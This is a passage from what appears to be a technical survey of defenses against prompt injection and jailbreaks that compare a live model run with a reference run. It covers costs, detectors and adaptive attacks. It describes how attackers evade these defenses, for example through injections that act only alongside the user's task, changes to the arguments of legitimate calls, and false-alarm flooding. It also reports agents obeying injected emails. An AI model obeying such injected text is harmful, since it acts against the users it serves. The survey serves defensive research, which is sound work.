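*APEX* (2026) applies the same idea in text. Before the agent reads anything untrusted, the defense turns the user's request into a contract that lists the permitted actions and the allowed sources for each action's details. For a request to pay the bill in a certain file, the contract might allow one payment, with the amount and account number taken from that file. A second payment would fail the check, as would an account number taken from an email. In the developers' tests, no attacks succeeded on five benchmarks, and 0.56% of attacks succeeded on a sixth.

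A contract describes what the user authorised instead of estimating what the model would have done, as a reference run does, so nobody has to write a clean version of the email. It still does not cover harm that falls within the user's authorisation. In the developers' example, a user asks for a reply based on an email thread, and the attacker influences only what the reply says.

### Evidence and pressure in one sentence

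Yang and Yeung acknowledge that a reference prompt is harder to construct when one phrase contains both pressure and evidence, or when the evidence is only implied. With an imperfect reference, the defense corrects too little or too much.

Suppose a user writes "my doctor told me it's the other drug, so stop arguing". The model's own knowledge puts the log-odds for the other drug at −2, the doctor's opinion adds 3 and the user's insistence adds 2, so the undefended model ends up at +3. The correct value leaves out the insistence and is +1, which still favours the other drug, but with less confidence.

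A reference prompt that omits the whole sentence gives −2, and the model keeps its answer. Omitting only "so stop arguing" gives +1 if those words were the only source of pressure. If the user also mentioned the doctor partly to intimidate, the result is somewhere between +1 and +3. If the user invented the doctor, the sentence contains no evidence, so deleting all of it is correct and −2 is the right value. The text is the same in each case, so no editing rule can be right every time.

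Yang and Yeung settle such cases in their benchmark by stating how reliable the user is. No such figure is available for real users, so a model asked to write the reference prompt would have to estimate it, and the message it was editing might influence that estimate.

They expect the clamp to worsen gradually as its reference worsens. That is plausible on average over many requests, because the clamp largely reproduces the reference run's answer. For a single request, the answer still flips as soon as the log-odds cross zero. The only faulty reference in their tests came from a different question, so they did not measure how much damage a partly wrong one does.

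### Jailbreaks written by the user

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker, so none of the request can be trusted. Most of the sources above therefore can't supply a reference prompt. A defense that trusts the user's words and distrusts all other text would trust the whole attack. Zhu and colleagues assume for MELON that every user task is legitimate, and TaskTracker takes the user's task as its clean starting point.

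AttriGuard's results on a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, show the effect of this assumption. With GPT-4.1-mini, AttriGuard reduced the success rate of the attack that names the available tools from 94.25% to 38.50%, although it had stopped the same kind of attack completely on AgentDojo. According to the AttriGuard paper, the user's own instruction asked for the sensitive action in a fair number of the test cases. AttriGuard attributed those calls to the user and allowed them, as its design requires.

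Another model could rewrite the prompt to leave only the plain request, but a model that can find a dangerous request inside a story has already done most of the detection. If the protected model refuses the plain request, the provider could act on that refusal, and comparing it with the live run would add little.

The rewrite could also remove context that makes a request acceptable, such as the fact that a user asking about lethal doses is a toxicologist. Without that context, the reference run may refuse a professional who has a good reason to ask. But if the rewrite keeps the user's stated profession, an attacker can falsely claim one. Contrastive decoding avoids this choice because it doesn't change the user's message.

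### When the user tells the agent to follow a document

The hardest case for a reference prompt is when the user tells the agent to do what a document says. The document's influence on the agent is then undisguised and is what the user asked for.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, tested how much the right action depends on such a request. They wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails, with the two emails in each pair differing in one clause. In one pair, the first version claims that the recipient's email assistant is authorised to send acknowledgements, and the second says only that an automated reply would be fine. The user then asked the agent either just to summarise the emails or to reply to them. Replying to the same email is wrong if the user asked only for a summary, but right if the user asked for a reply.

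Llama 3.3 70B replied in over 97% of cases when the user had asked for replies. When the user had asked only for a summary, it still replied to 54.0% of the emails that claimed authority and 49.8% of the others. Two classifiers that read the email without the user's request did about as well as guessing at telling the two situations apart. A reference prompt that keeps the user's request and weakens the email could handle both, because the request shows whether the user wants replies.

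Editing the document to make a reference prompt stops working when the right action depends on whether a claim in the document is true. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian describe an email that requests a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. If the reference prompt omits that statement, the defense blocks the refund even when the approval is real, and if the prompt keeps it, the defense accepts a forged approval. They generalise this into an informal impossibility argument. Whatever condition would make an action appropriate, an attacker can claim that it holds, so an agent that can't check must either accept some false claims or reject some true ones. Checking the company's records would show whether the refund was approved, but rerunning the model on an edited email would not.

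*On Task, Off Track* (2026) proposes a rule for less extreme cases. Untrusted content may supply information and guidance for the task, but it can't authorise a departure from what the user asked. He et al. give an example where this rule works. A user asks the agent to read a web page and email Alice if it is in English, or Bob if it isn't. Whoever writes the page can determine which of the two gets the email, but an email to Carol would be a departure, and AttriGuard should catch it.

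The rule is harder to apply when the attacker's goal looks like part of the task. In a test by He and colleagues, every attack that got past AttriGuard tried to make the agent visit a certain website. The injected text needed only to mention that more information was available there. Since an agent might reasonably look up more information, the call also appeared in the reference run.

If the user says "Complete the to-do list in this file", almost nothing the file calls for would count as a departure from the request, and AttriGuard isn't meant to cover such requests. The request covers an item added by an attacker just as it covers the items the user expected. The input doesn't contain the user's wishes about the added item, so no edited version of the input can reveal whether the user would have wanted it. The agent could ask the user to confirm, but AttriGuard wouldn't flag the item,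 so the agent would have to ask before every serious action that the file calls for.

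## What the second run costs and how the cost can be cut

For every request, the defense has to run the model a second time on a reference prompt, even though most requests contain no attack. In the simplest design, this doubles the computing bill. How much a provider can save depends mainly on how early the two prompts first differ and how often the defense compares the runs.

### Counting the operations

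Under a common rule, a forward pass takes about $2N$ arithmetic operations per token, where $N$ is the number of active parameters (the weights the model uses for each token). *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper on safeguards at Anthropic, uses this rule to compare monitoring methods.

Take a model with 20 billion active parameters, a prompt of 8,000 tokens and an answer of 500. The live run costs

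$$2 \times 20 \times 10^9 \times 8{,}500 = 3.4 \times 10^{14} \text{ operations}$$

A second run of the same length doubles the number of tokens processed. Suppose each run has an 8,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer. If the first 6,000 tokens of both prompts are identical, the server can reuse their KV cache. The second run then processes only 2,000 prompt tokens and 500 answer tokens, which is 29% of the 8,500 tokens in a full run.

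A defense like Yang and Yeung's clamp needs only the model's state at the end of the reference prompt, so the second run can stop before the model generates an answer. Reading the prompt alone adds 94% to the compute without reuse and 24% with it. Skipping the answer saves little here because the prompt is 16 times as long as the answer.

The saving from reuse depends heavily on where the prompts first differ:

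| Identical tokens at the start | Extra compute, full second run | Extra compute, prompt only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 94% |
| 500 | 94% | 88% |
| 4,000 | 53% | 47% |
| 6,000 | 29% | 24% |
| 7,900 | 7% | 1% |

A sycophancy defense can come close to the last row if the user's insistence is the final message of a long conversation. A prompt injection defense falls near the top of the table if the agent opened the injected email first.

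The $2N$ rule leaves out attention to earlier tokens, which takes more compute as the text gets longer. The table slightly understates the extra compute because the tokens that the second run can't share come last and have the most text to attend to. With 6,000 shared tokens, the second run repeats about half of the attention work. If attention made up a tenth of the live run's compute, the second run would add about 31% to that compute instead of 29%.

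The second run also takes up memory. Suppose the model has 48 layers, each with eight key-value heads of dimension 128, and stores each number in two bytes. Every token then needs

$$2 \times 48 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 = 196{,}608 \text{ bytes}$$

where the first 2 counts the key and the value. The 2,500 unshared tokens need about 0.5 GB, and a second run that shares nothing needs 1.7 GB. On a server with 40 GB free for caches, there would be room for 23 live requests without the defense, 18 with a shared opening and 11 with no sharing.

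### Where the shared opening ends

Exact reuse of stored keys and values stops at the first changed token. In the first layer, a token's key and value depend only on the token and its position, but from the second layer upwards they also depend on earlier tokens through attention. If token 6,001 differs between the prompts, the keys and values of every later token therefore differ in those layers. Replacing the suspect text with harmless text of equal length keeps the later tokens in position, but their keys and values above the first layer still can't be reused exactly.

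Zhu and colleagues suggest that a KV cache could reduce MELON's latency because the masked and live runs largely overlap, but exact reuse is possible only up to the first token that differs. MELON replaces the user's request, which usually comes right after the system prompt and tool descriptions, so the masked run can reuse the cache only for those. If they take up 1,500 of 8,000 tokens, it can reuse at most 1,500, even if it repeats 6,000 tokens of tool results word for word.

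AttriGuard's reference prompt diverges later because it keeps the user's request and changes only the tool results. In a long task, however, the first tool result still comes early.

Agents can save more computation by reusing the reference run's own cache from one step to the next. AttriGuard rewrites only the newest tool result and keeps its earlier rewrites, so each reference prompt begins with the previous one. MELON's masked input can grow the same way if each new result goes at the end.

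Suppose an agent starts with 3,000 tokens of instructions and makes ten tool calls, each with a 50-token call and a 500-token result. With caching, the live run processes 8,500 tokens before its final answer. If the defense starts a fresh reference run after each result, the first processes 3,550 tokens and the last processes 8,500. All ten reference runs, including the calls they propose, total 60,750 tokens, about seven times the live run. If the server keeps the reference run's cache between steps, the total falls to about 6,000 tokens, or 71% of the live run, but the server has to hold two caches in memory while the agent waits for its tools.

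In contrastive decoding, the two prompts differ from the start. An operator can cache each of the two fixed system prompts, but the model still has to process the user's message under both and compute every answer token twice, so the defense still takes close to twice the computation of a single run.

### Time, memory and money

Running a model twice can take hardly longer than running it once, but still cost twice as much. If a server processes both prompts at once on hardware that would otherwise be idle, the user waits only for the slower run. The provider still has to compute both runs, though, and an API customer still pays for two calls. Zhu and colleagues argue that batching hides most of the delay from MELON's masked run, leaving the embedding service as the main source of added latency, but they put the API cost at about twice that of an undefended agent.

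How much batching reduces the delay depends on the phase of inference. Prefill is usually limited by computing speed, so a second long prompt competes with the first unless the server has spare processors. Decode is limited by loading from memory, and two sequences in one batch need the weights loaded only once. If the 20 billion parameters in the example are the whole model and take two bytes each, every decode step loads 40 GB of weights. A second sequence adds a cache of at most 1.7 GB, or about 4% more data to load.

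This advantage shrinks on a busy server. With 30 live requests in the batch, each step loads about 50 GB of caches on top of the weights. Pairing each request with an unshared reference run raises the total per step from 90 GB to 140 GB, an increase of 56%. Large providers try to keep their batches full, so they can't count on the second run adding little memory traffic.

Some steps can't run in parallel. In AttriGuard, He and colleagues' procedure, the agent first proposes a tool call. A second model then rewrites the newest tool result, the reference run starts, and sometimes a judge has to compare the calls. Rewriting is slow because the model generates the new text token by token. At 100 tokens per second, a 2,000-token document takes 20 seconds. The defense could start rewriting as soon as the document arrives, but that work would be wasted if the agent's next output is a plain answer,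 which AttriGuard doesn't check. AgentSentry avoids most of this delay by using ordinary software to delete the suspect text.

Defenses also differ in what they require of the serving software. A defense that compares tool calls can send two ordinary requests. CausalArmor scores several versions of the input in one batched call to vLLM, an open-source serving engine, and Kim and colleagues note that it can split the batch if memory runs out. A clamp requires more extensive changes to the software, which must either pause the live run at the edited layer until the reference run reaches it, or process both runs in one batch and copy activations between them. The software must also prevent other requests from reusing the edited run's cache, because an unedited run would compute different values for the same text.

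### Measured overheads

In the table, each figure is a multiple of the undefended agent's cost in the same test. All tests used AgentDojo.

| Defense | Measured by | Attack present | Latency | Calls or tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MELON | Kim and colleagues | No | 2.21–2.31 | not given |
| MELON | Kim and colleagues | Yes | 2.41–3.12 | not given |
| MELON | He and colleagues | Yes | 1.44 (Gemini), 2.07 (Llama) | Input tokens 0.94, 1.84 |
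| AttriGuard | He and colleagues | Yes | 2.82 (Gemini), 2.90 (Llama) | Input tokens 1.07, 1.99 |
| AttriGuard | Zhang and colleagues | Yes | 2.02 | Calls 1.75 |
| AgentSentry | Zhang and colleagues | No | 2.22 | Calls 1.79, all tokens 2.51 |
| AgentSentry | Zhang and colleagues | Yes | 1.90 | Calls 2.12, all tokens 1.99 |
| CausalArmor | Kim and colleagues | No | 1.22–1.30 | not given |
| CausalArmor | Kim and colleagues | Yes | 1.43–1.96 | not given |

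When there was no attack, the agent took more than twice as long with MELON as without it, which seems to conflict with the claim that parallel runs add little delay. The testers may have run the two calls one after the other, so a better implementation could be faster. But an operator who adapts the published code might see a similar slowdown.

Measurements under attack can understate a defense's overhead. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, AttriGuard seems to add only 7% to the input tokens. He et al. explain that the undefended Gemini agent often obeys the injection and spends extra tokens on the attacker's task. AttriGuard blocks that task early, which saves enough tokens to offset much of what the reference run uses. Most of an operator's traffic contains no attack, so it offers no such saving. The token counts also leave out the models that rewrite the text and judge the calls, although the latency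 figures include them.

AgentSentry also has a higher relative latency on harmless tasks (2.22) than on attacked ones (1.90), because harmless tasks have no attacker's branch to cut short. It lengthened the average harmless task from 17 to 38 seconds.

AgentSentry compares four conditions after each tool result, but it doesn't need four extra calls. The live proposal serves as one condition, and if the cleaning step finds nothing to delete, the cleaned versions are identical to the originals, so only the probe needs a new call. The measurements are consistent with about one extra call per tool result. Harmless tasks averaged 4.49 calls without the defense and 8.04 with it, an increase of 3.55. The agent's first call normally comes before any tool result, so about 3.5 calls per task follow one. The extra calls averaged about 2,000 tokens, compared with about 1,000 for the agent's own, so tokens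 rose faster than calls.

Some defenses that don't compare runs take even longer. CaMeL, which plans the agent's steps before the agent sees any untrusted text, took 14 times as long as an undefended agent on Gemini and seven times as long on Llama in tests by He and colleagues. DRIFT, which derives rules from the user's request and cleans every tool result, took 4.7 to 5.8 times as long on harmless tasks in tests by Kim and colleagues. A small classifier called PIGuard added at most 22% to the running time, but it reduced the share of harmless tasks that the Gemini 2.5 Flash agent completed from 54% to 33%.

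For the decoding defenses, the $2N$ rule gives a rough estimate:

- Contrasting two system prompts on the same model adds about 100%.
- SafeDecoding uses its fine-tuned copy for only the first few tokens of the answer. However, the copy has different weights and can't use the original model's cache, so it has to process the whole prompt itself. In the 8,500-token example, that adds about 94%.
- SecDecoding runs two small models beside the large one. Two models of 1.5 billion parameters add 43% to a model with 7 billion and only 4% to one with 72 billion.
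- Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding adds about 8% when TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, assists a model with 13 billion. It may even save time, because the large model checks several drafted tokens at once.

### Smaller models and fewer checks

CausalArmor has the lowest latency of the agent defenses in the table because it runs its test on a 12-billion-parameter model instead of the agent's own model, and it tests only privileged actions.

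The test can need a lot of compute despite its low latency. For $n$ untrusted spans, the small model has to score the proposed action on $n+2$ inputs: the full input, one without the user's request, and one for each span with that span removed. Kim and colleagues point out that batching keeps the number of successive calls constant, while total compute and memory grow with the number of spans. With five tool results in an 8,000-token input, the model processes seven inputs, or up to 56,000 tokens. On a 12-billion-parameter model, a single check then takes about four times the compute of the live run in the 20-billion-parameter example.

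Prefix reuse reduces this compute considerably, because each shortened input matches the full one up to the deleted part. If the input is 3,000 tokens ending with a short request, followed by five results of 1,000 tokens each, the small proxy model processes about 23,000 tokens in total. That still takes 1.6 times as much compute as the live run. For an agent with 200 billion active parameters, the same check would add only 16% to the live run's compute. The proxy therefore saves compute mainly when the agent's model is much larger than the proxy.

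A small model also can't use the large model's cache. In the first example, a second run on the live model takes 29% of the compute of a full run because it can skip 6,000 of the 8,500 tokens. A proxy has to process all 8,500, so it uses less compute than that second run only if it has fewer than about 5.9 billion parameters. Kim and colleagues found that proxies above 8 billion parameters caught most attacks, so a proxy small enough to save compute here might miss too many attacks.

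A proxy is also harder to justify for defenses that correct an answer. CausalArmor only has to identify which part of the input caused an action, and Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which such influence scores correlated at 0.94 between models that differed tenfold in size. A clamp has to copy activations from the live model itself, because a smaller model's vectors have a different meaning and usually a different length.

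Checking only privileged actions can save more computation than using a smaller model. If an agent makes nine searches and then sends one email, CausalArmor tests only the email, one step out of ten. It also skips the test when the input contains no untrusted spans. The saving depends on which tools the operator lists as privileged, and a tool that seems only to read can still do harm. For instance, opening a web address can leak data that the agent has put in the address.

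The saving also shrinks under attack. CausalArmor runs its sanitizer, a full language model, only when a span fails the test, so its latency on Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 1.30 on harmless tasks to as much as 1.96 under attack. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that if many steps fail the test, the overhead can approach that of sanitizing everything.

### A second run only on suspicion

A provider can also run a cheap detector on every request and start the second run only when the detector raises an alarm. If the live run costs 1, the expected cost per request is

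$$1 + g + p\,c$$

where $g$ is the cost of the detector, $p$ the share of requests that it flags and $c$ the cost of the second run. All costs are relative to the live run.

Suppose the detector is a separate model with one billion parameters and the live model has 20 billion. The detector processes the same tokens, so $g = 0.05$. If it flags 10% of requests ($p = 0.10$) and a second run takes as much compute as the first ($c = 1$), the total is $1 + 0.05 + 0.10 = 1.15$, compared with 2 when the second run is always on. With prefix reuse and $c = 0.29$, the total is 1.08 instead of 1.29. The less compute the second run takes, the less the detector can save. The detector reduces total compute only if $g$ is below $(1-p)\,c$.

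A probe can make $g$ almost zero because it is a small classifier that runs on activations the live model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a linear probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 operations per token. The model itself takes 54 billion, so the probe adds less than 0.001%.

The delay falls on a small share of requests, which the average overhead doesn't show. If the detector flags 5.5% of requests, most users notice nothing, but those whose requests are flagged wait for the entire second run, which can't start before the alarm. These delays add up when an agent takes many steps. If each of ten steps independently had a 5.5% chance of an alarm, 43% of tasks would include at least one.

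The greater drawback is that the second run can't stop attacks the detector misses, because it never happens for them. If doing the second run every time would stop 99% of attacks and the detector flags 90% of attacks, the combination stops about 89%, so the share that gets through rises from 1% to about 11%.

The case for doing the second run only on requests that a detector flags depends on how common and how harmful attacks are. If a second run costs 0.2 cents and the detector flags 5.5% of requests, this saves about $1,890 per million requests. If one request in 100,000 contains an attack that would succeed, and the detector misses a tenth of these attacks, one extra attack gets through per million requests. The saving is worthwhile only if a successful attack does less than $1,890 of damage. That may be true of an assistant that summarises news, but probably not of one that makes payments.

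Detectors can do much worse on inputs unlike those they were trained on. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. The probe they selected missed 8.6% of short attack requests, 26.3% of those that developed over several turns and 42.5% of those that another model had rewritten as part of a narrative. Agents that read many documents also have long inputs, and a simpler linear probe missed 99% of attack requests inside very long inputs, where averaging over all tokens diluted the signal.

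Those miss rates come from a strict threshold, because the researchers weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. A detector that only triggers a second run can use a looser threshold, since a false alarm then adds some compute and delay instead of causing a refusal. A looser threshold raises $p$ but catches more attacks.

Relying on a probe also limits who can use this approach. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse (2026)* describes a probe that needs the target model's activations and implements one fixed policy. Whether it transfers to other deployed systems is still unknown. An API customer without access to those activations needs a separate model or simple rules for a trigger that takes little compute, and a provider would have to train new probes for injections and for sycophancy.

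### What production monitors cost

The overhead of safeguards that large providers already use suggests how much they will accept. Anthropic's first published Constitutional Classifiers, models that check requests and answers for dangerous content such as help with chemical weapons, increased compute by 23%. Cunningham and colleagues write that this overhead and the refusal rate made the system less practical to deploy. In the 6,000-token example, the always-on second run that needs the least compute adds 24%.

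They then tested three newer designs:

| System | Compute relative to the previous generation | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One larger classifier on every exchange | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

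The formula for selective triggering explains the gain in the last row. In the third design, the first classifier uses about a third as much compute as the second and passes on roughly 10% of traffic. In units of the second classifier's compute, the total is $0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43$, and the first stage accounts for 77% of it. Replacing the first classifier with a probe removes almost all of that stage's compute, and the probe passes on about 5.5% of traffic. The total falls to about 0.055, which matches the eightfold reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report.

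The final system ran on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, but its results were not acted on. Its compute is reported only relative to the previous generation. If the previous generation used about as much compute as the published system, the final system would add around 0.8% to the live model's compute. For the same added compute, a full second run could happen on fewer than 1% of requests, or fewer than 3% if prefix reuse cut the second run's compute to 29% of a full run. The probe's alarm rate of 5.5% would be above both limits.

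Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar design. They note that monitoring every interaction with a comparably capable language model could double the cost, as a full second run would. Their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model monitor, and their findings informed the probes that Google uses in Gemini. Their two-stage design uses the probe's result when its score is very high or very low and passes only the uncertain cases to a language model. In their tests, passing about 8% of queries to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than the probe or that model alone, though the uncertainty was large.

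These monitors look for a few kinds of dangerous content, which a provider can define in advance, and can refuse the whole request. Most two-run defenses address a different problem, because an injected instruction to forward an email may contain nothing dangerous in itself. Zhu and colleagues argue that protecting agents from injections justifies doubling the API cost. Kim and colleagues give more weight to the delay on harmless requests, since those make up most real traffic. An operator could reasonably accept double the cost for an agent that moves money but reject it for a chatbot that answers millions of casual questions.

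## Attacks on the reference prompt and on the comparison

A second run is worth doing only if an attacker who knows about it can't easily get around it. Tests with fixed attack templates reveal little about this. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared attacks designed with and without the defense in place. They added eight defenses to Gemini 2.0, including warnings, paraphrasing and classifiers. Three automated methods then searched for injected text that would make the model leak a user's passport number through a calendar entry. Each method searched once against the undefended model and once with each defense switched on. In 16 of the 24 combinations of defense and method, the attack found against the defended model was at least as successful as the one found against the undefended model.

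In the remaining eight combinations, the attack developed without the defense did better. Shi and colleagues suspect that some defenses give the search noisy feedback but can still be broken. A low success rate in an adaptive test can therefore mean that the search was poor, so an evaluator should also report results for attacks developed without the defense.

### Adaptive tests of two-run defenses

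Of the defenses that compare an agent's actions, AttriGuard has had the most demanding test. He et al. gave their attacker the user's exact task and a description of the defense. After each attempt, the attacker learned which calls the defense had blocked and what its intermediate checks had found. An automated search used this feedback to revise the injected text, with up to 200 full attempts on each of 61 randomly chosen AgentDojo cases. They also tried 500 attempts on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

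| Defense | Model | Fixed attacks | Adaptive, 200 attempts | Adaptive, 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttriGuard | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 6.6% | 6.6% |
| PromptArmor | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 29.5% | 31.1% |
| PIGuard | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.9% | 52.5% | 57.4% |
| MELON | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 82.0% | 90.2% |
| AttriGuard | Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 9.8% | not reported |
| PromptArmor | Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 41.0% | not reported |
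| PIGuard | Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 55.7% | not reported |

MELON stopped every fixed attack in this sample, but the adaptive attacker succeeded in 50 of the 61 cases. Half of those successes took about ten attempts or fewer. Zhu and colleagues had tested MELON only against four fixed templates.

AttriGuard failed in four cases on Gemini and six on Llama. With so few failures, the 95% interval for the Gemini failure rate is wide, from about 2% to 16%, but still well below PromptArmor's 29.5%. The larger search budget produced no additional successful attacks against AttriGuard, so the low rate doesn't seem to come from stopping the search too early.

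The test somewhat favoured AttriGuard, though, because He and colleagues used its strongest rewriting level, while their main results on ordinary tasks come from the middle level. The attack's success rate also depends on the attacker's goal. Every success came from the injected website visit described earlier, so a benchmark with more goals that could pass for part of the user's task would probably have produced a higher rate.

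Kim and colleagues tested CausalArmor on DoomArena, a benchmark in which a language model plays the attacker. The attacker reads the conversation between a customer and a shop's agent, then changes the product database in response. With Gemini 3 Pro as the agent, attacks succeeded 88.9% of the time without a defense and 3.7% with CausalArmor, while benign utility fell from 73.6% to 71.0%. Kim and colleagues don't report that the attacker knew about CausalArmor or received feedback from it. PIGuard reduced attack success to 5.6% on the same benchmark, but it failed in more than half of the cases in the AttriGuard test. The benchmarks and models differ, but the gap suggests that DoomArena's attacker is much easier to stop than one that can study the defense.

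Zhang and colleagues wrote 36 attack variants aimed at particular parts of AgentSentry's procedure. Only 19 worked on an undefended agent. AgentSentry stopped 17 of those and missed two, a failure rate of 10.5% (95% interval about 1% to 33%). The variants were prepared in advance, apparently without a search that used failed attempts to improve later ones, so the result is hard to compare with AttriGuard's.

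The published tests of the clamp and of Adversarial Contrastive Decoding used fixed prompts, which leaves their resistance to an adaptive attacker unknown.

### Influence that remains in the reference run

The clamp, AttriGuard and AgentSentry all assume that the reference run is free of the harmful influence. This assumption failed when Zhang and colleagues switched off AgentSentry's cleaning step and left the rest of the defense in place, because the supposedly clean text was then identical to the original. In 560 attacks on an office agent, the success rate rose from 0% to 22.5%, about the same as with no defense.

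Partial cleaning also weakens the defense. When AgentSentry deleted only half of each passage it had identified as an instruction, six of the 19 working variants succeeded instead of two.

CausalArmor, which removes one span at a time, also works only if the harmful influence is concentrated in one span. Kim and colleagues expect most attacks to meet this condition, since an instruction in ordinary language usually has one decisive passage. They concede that an ideal attacker could spread the influence so thinly that no span crosses the threshold, and suggest testing groups of spans together. The number of tests would grow quickly, since an agent with 20 tool results has 190 pairs to test, compared with 20 single spans.

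### Influence that depends on the user's request

MELON works only if the harmful influence is present in its reference run and takes effect there without the user's request. That was generally true of the attacks its developers studied, but an attacker can write one that behaves differently. If the injected text takes effect only in combination with the user's task, the masked reference run has no matching tool call and MELON raises no alarm. We can't tell from the 82.0% success rate how often this was the reason, but the result shows that MELON's assumptions are much less reliable against an attacker who can keep trying.

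AttriGuard has the opposite weakness. Because it keeps the user's request, it misses a harmful call that the request alone makes plausible. Requiring a call to pass both tests would not catch every attack. If the attacker's goal fits the user's task closely enough, the call may disappear when MELON removes the task and survive when AttriGuard keeps it. Both defenses would then treat the call as legitimate.

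Contrastive decoding depends on the harmful answer being more likely under the opposite system prompt than under the safe one. In tests by Si and colleagues, the subtraction made some models refuse fewer undisguised harmful requests, which suggests that this condition can fail even when nobody is trying to defeat the defense.

### Misleading the model that prepares the reference

AttriGuard's rewriting model and CausalArmor's sanitizer both read text that the attacker may have written. If that text causes either one to leave an instruction unchanged, the reference run will contain that instruction.

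In the adaptive search against AttriGuard, some texts demanded that no processing stage modify them, but none of these attempts succeeded. He and colleagues attribute this to the narrow tasks of the models involved. The rewriting model has a short input and a specialised prompt, which makes it harder to divert than a general agent. The judge that compares calls is even better protected, because it receives only the user's request and the proposed calls. The attacker's text can reach the judge only if the agent copies it into a call.

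The evidence for rewriting in general is weaker. Shi and colleagues tested eight defenses, including paraphrasing, in which a second model rewords the retrieved text. Paraphrasing had only a marginal effect, even against attacks designed without accounting for it. A paraphrased command can still be a command, whereas AttriGuard instructs its model to turn commands into reports. An update to the rewriting model could change the result, as He and colleagues acknowledge, so an operator would have to repeat the security tests after each update.

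AgentSentry can delete only the instructions that the model copies out for it. In a trial on OpenClaw, a platform for agents that run on a user's own computer, AgentSentry raised an alarm in 113 of 120 attacks and in two of 60 harmless workflows. In four of the seven missed attacks, the model had returned no passage that the software could match to the retrieved text, so AgentSentry had nothing to delete.

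### Attacks on the arguments of a legitimate call

All four agent defenses rely on an attack showing up in an action they compare. This is most likely when the attacker needs a tool that the user's task doesn't require. If the user asked for a summary and the agent proposes a bank transfer, the transfer stands out. He et al. call this kind of attack a control-flow attack. In a data-flow attack, the agent uses only the tools the task requires, but the attacker changes their inputs, such as the content of a post the user asked the agent to publish.

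Data-flow attacks are harder to catch because both runs should call the same tool. Limiting the agent to the tools it needs doesn't help. The defense has to compare the arguments, where harmless differences are common, so a strict comparison blocks legitimate work and a tolerant one may miss a harmful change. MELON compares only the recipients of emails, so it can't detect a change to the body. An argument isn't necessarily wrong because it came from untrusted text, since many correct arguments come from there too.

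A tool call can be unsafe even when the tool is authorised and the recipient is correct. Zhang and colleagues built 96 long workflows. In 48 of them, the attack changed the recipient of a message. In the other 48, it made the agent collect more information than the user had asked for and include it in a message the user had requested. AgentSentry failed in four of the recipient attacks and seven of the over-collection attacks.

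The defense caught most of the over-collection by tracking how the retrieved text's influence changed over several steps. Without this tracking, 43 of the 48 over-collection attacks succeeded, close to the rate with no defense, while the result for recipient attacks changed by only one case. In an over-collection attack, the call that sends the message looks the way the user would expect, so the evidence is in the earlier steps, where the agent opened files it didn't need.

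### False alarms and extra computation

The success rates above count an attack as successful only if the agent carries out the injected task. An attacker may be satisfied with less, such as stopping a competitor's agent from answering its email.

An attacker can fairly easily stop the user's work under MELON, because MELON ends the agent's run at each alarm. With GPT-4o, Zhu and colleagues found that the defended agent completed 68.0% of user tasks without an attack and 32.9% under their most effective attack template, although fewer than 1% of the attacks succeeded. The undefended agent's completion rate fell from 80.4% to 54.1%.

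An attacker gains less when the defense lets the agent continue. He and colleagues ran tests with the same type of template, and a Gemini agent completed 50.0% of user tasks with AttriGuard, 21.4% with MELON and 31.3% without a defense. He and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm a flagged call instead of blocking it. This would make false alarms less harmful, but an attacker who can cause many of them might teach users to approve requests without reading them.

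An attacker can also try to increase the compute a defense uses. This matters most for designs that run their compute-intensive steps only on suspicious requests. In the earlier example, a detector that flagged 10% of requests kept total compute at 1.15 times that of the live run. If an attacker gets every request flagged, the total rises to 2.05 times, slightly more than doing the second run every time without a detector. CausalArmor's selective sanitizing has the same weakness.

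AgentSentry also seems to add more model calls and tokens under attack. It added about 5.1 calls and 13,700 tokens per task on attacked office tasks, compared with 3.6 calls and 7,000 tokens on harmless tasks. The two sets of tasks differed, so attacks may explain only part of the increase.

Kim and colleagues recommend rate limits as one of several additional safeguards. A limit caps the bill, but the operator has to decide what the agent does once an attacker reaches the limit. If the agent stops, the attacker has disabled it, and if it continues without the second run, the defense can't detect later attacks.

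### Keeping the reference prompt secret

An operator could hide the wording of the reference prompt or the identity of the models that prepare and score it. Kim and colleagues advise keeping CausalArmor's proxy model confidential or changing it from time to time. An attacker who knows which model computes the scores can run a copy and refine an attack on it without triggering alarms at the target.

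Secrecy can also deprive the attacker of feedback. The search that defeated MELON used feedback from every failed attempt, and He and colleagues think an attacker is unlikely to have that much information in practice. Someone who emails a stranger's agent usually doesn't learn which calls the defense blocked. But if the agent is a commercial product, the attacker may be able to open an account and practise on their own inbox. Practice can be cheap, as when Shi and colleagues developed highly successful attacks on an undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash for less than $10. They designed each attack to work across many users' conversations without knowing what was in them.

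In eight of their 24 combinations, the more successful attack was developed without any access to the defense, so hiding the defense would have made no difference to it. They ran their adaptive tests specifically to avoid relying on secrecy. AttriGuard's low failure rate doesn't rely on secrecy either, since the attacker had a description of the defense. He and colleagues published the rewriting prompts and withheld only the successful attack texts.

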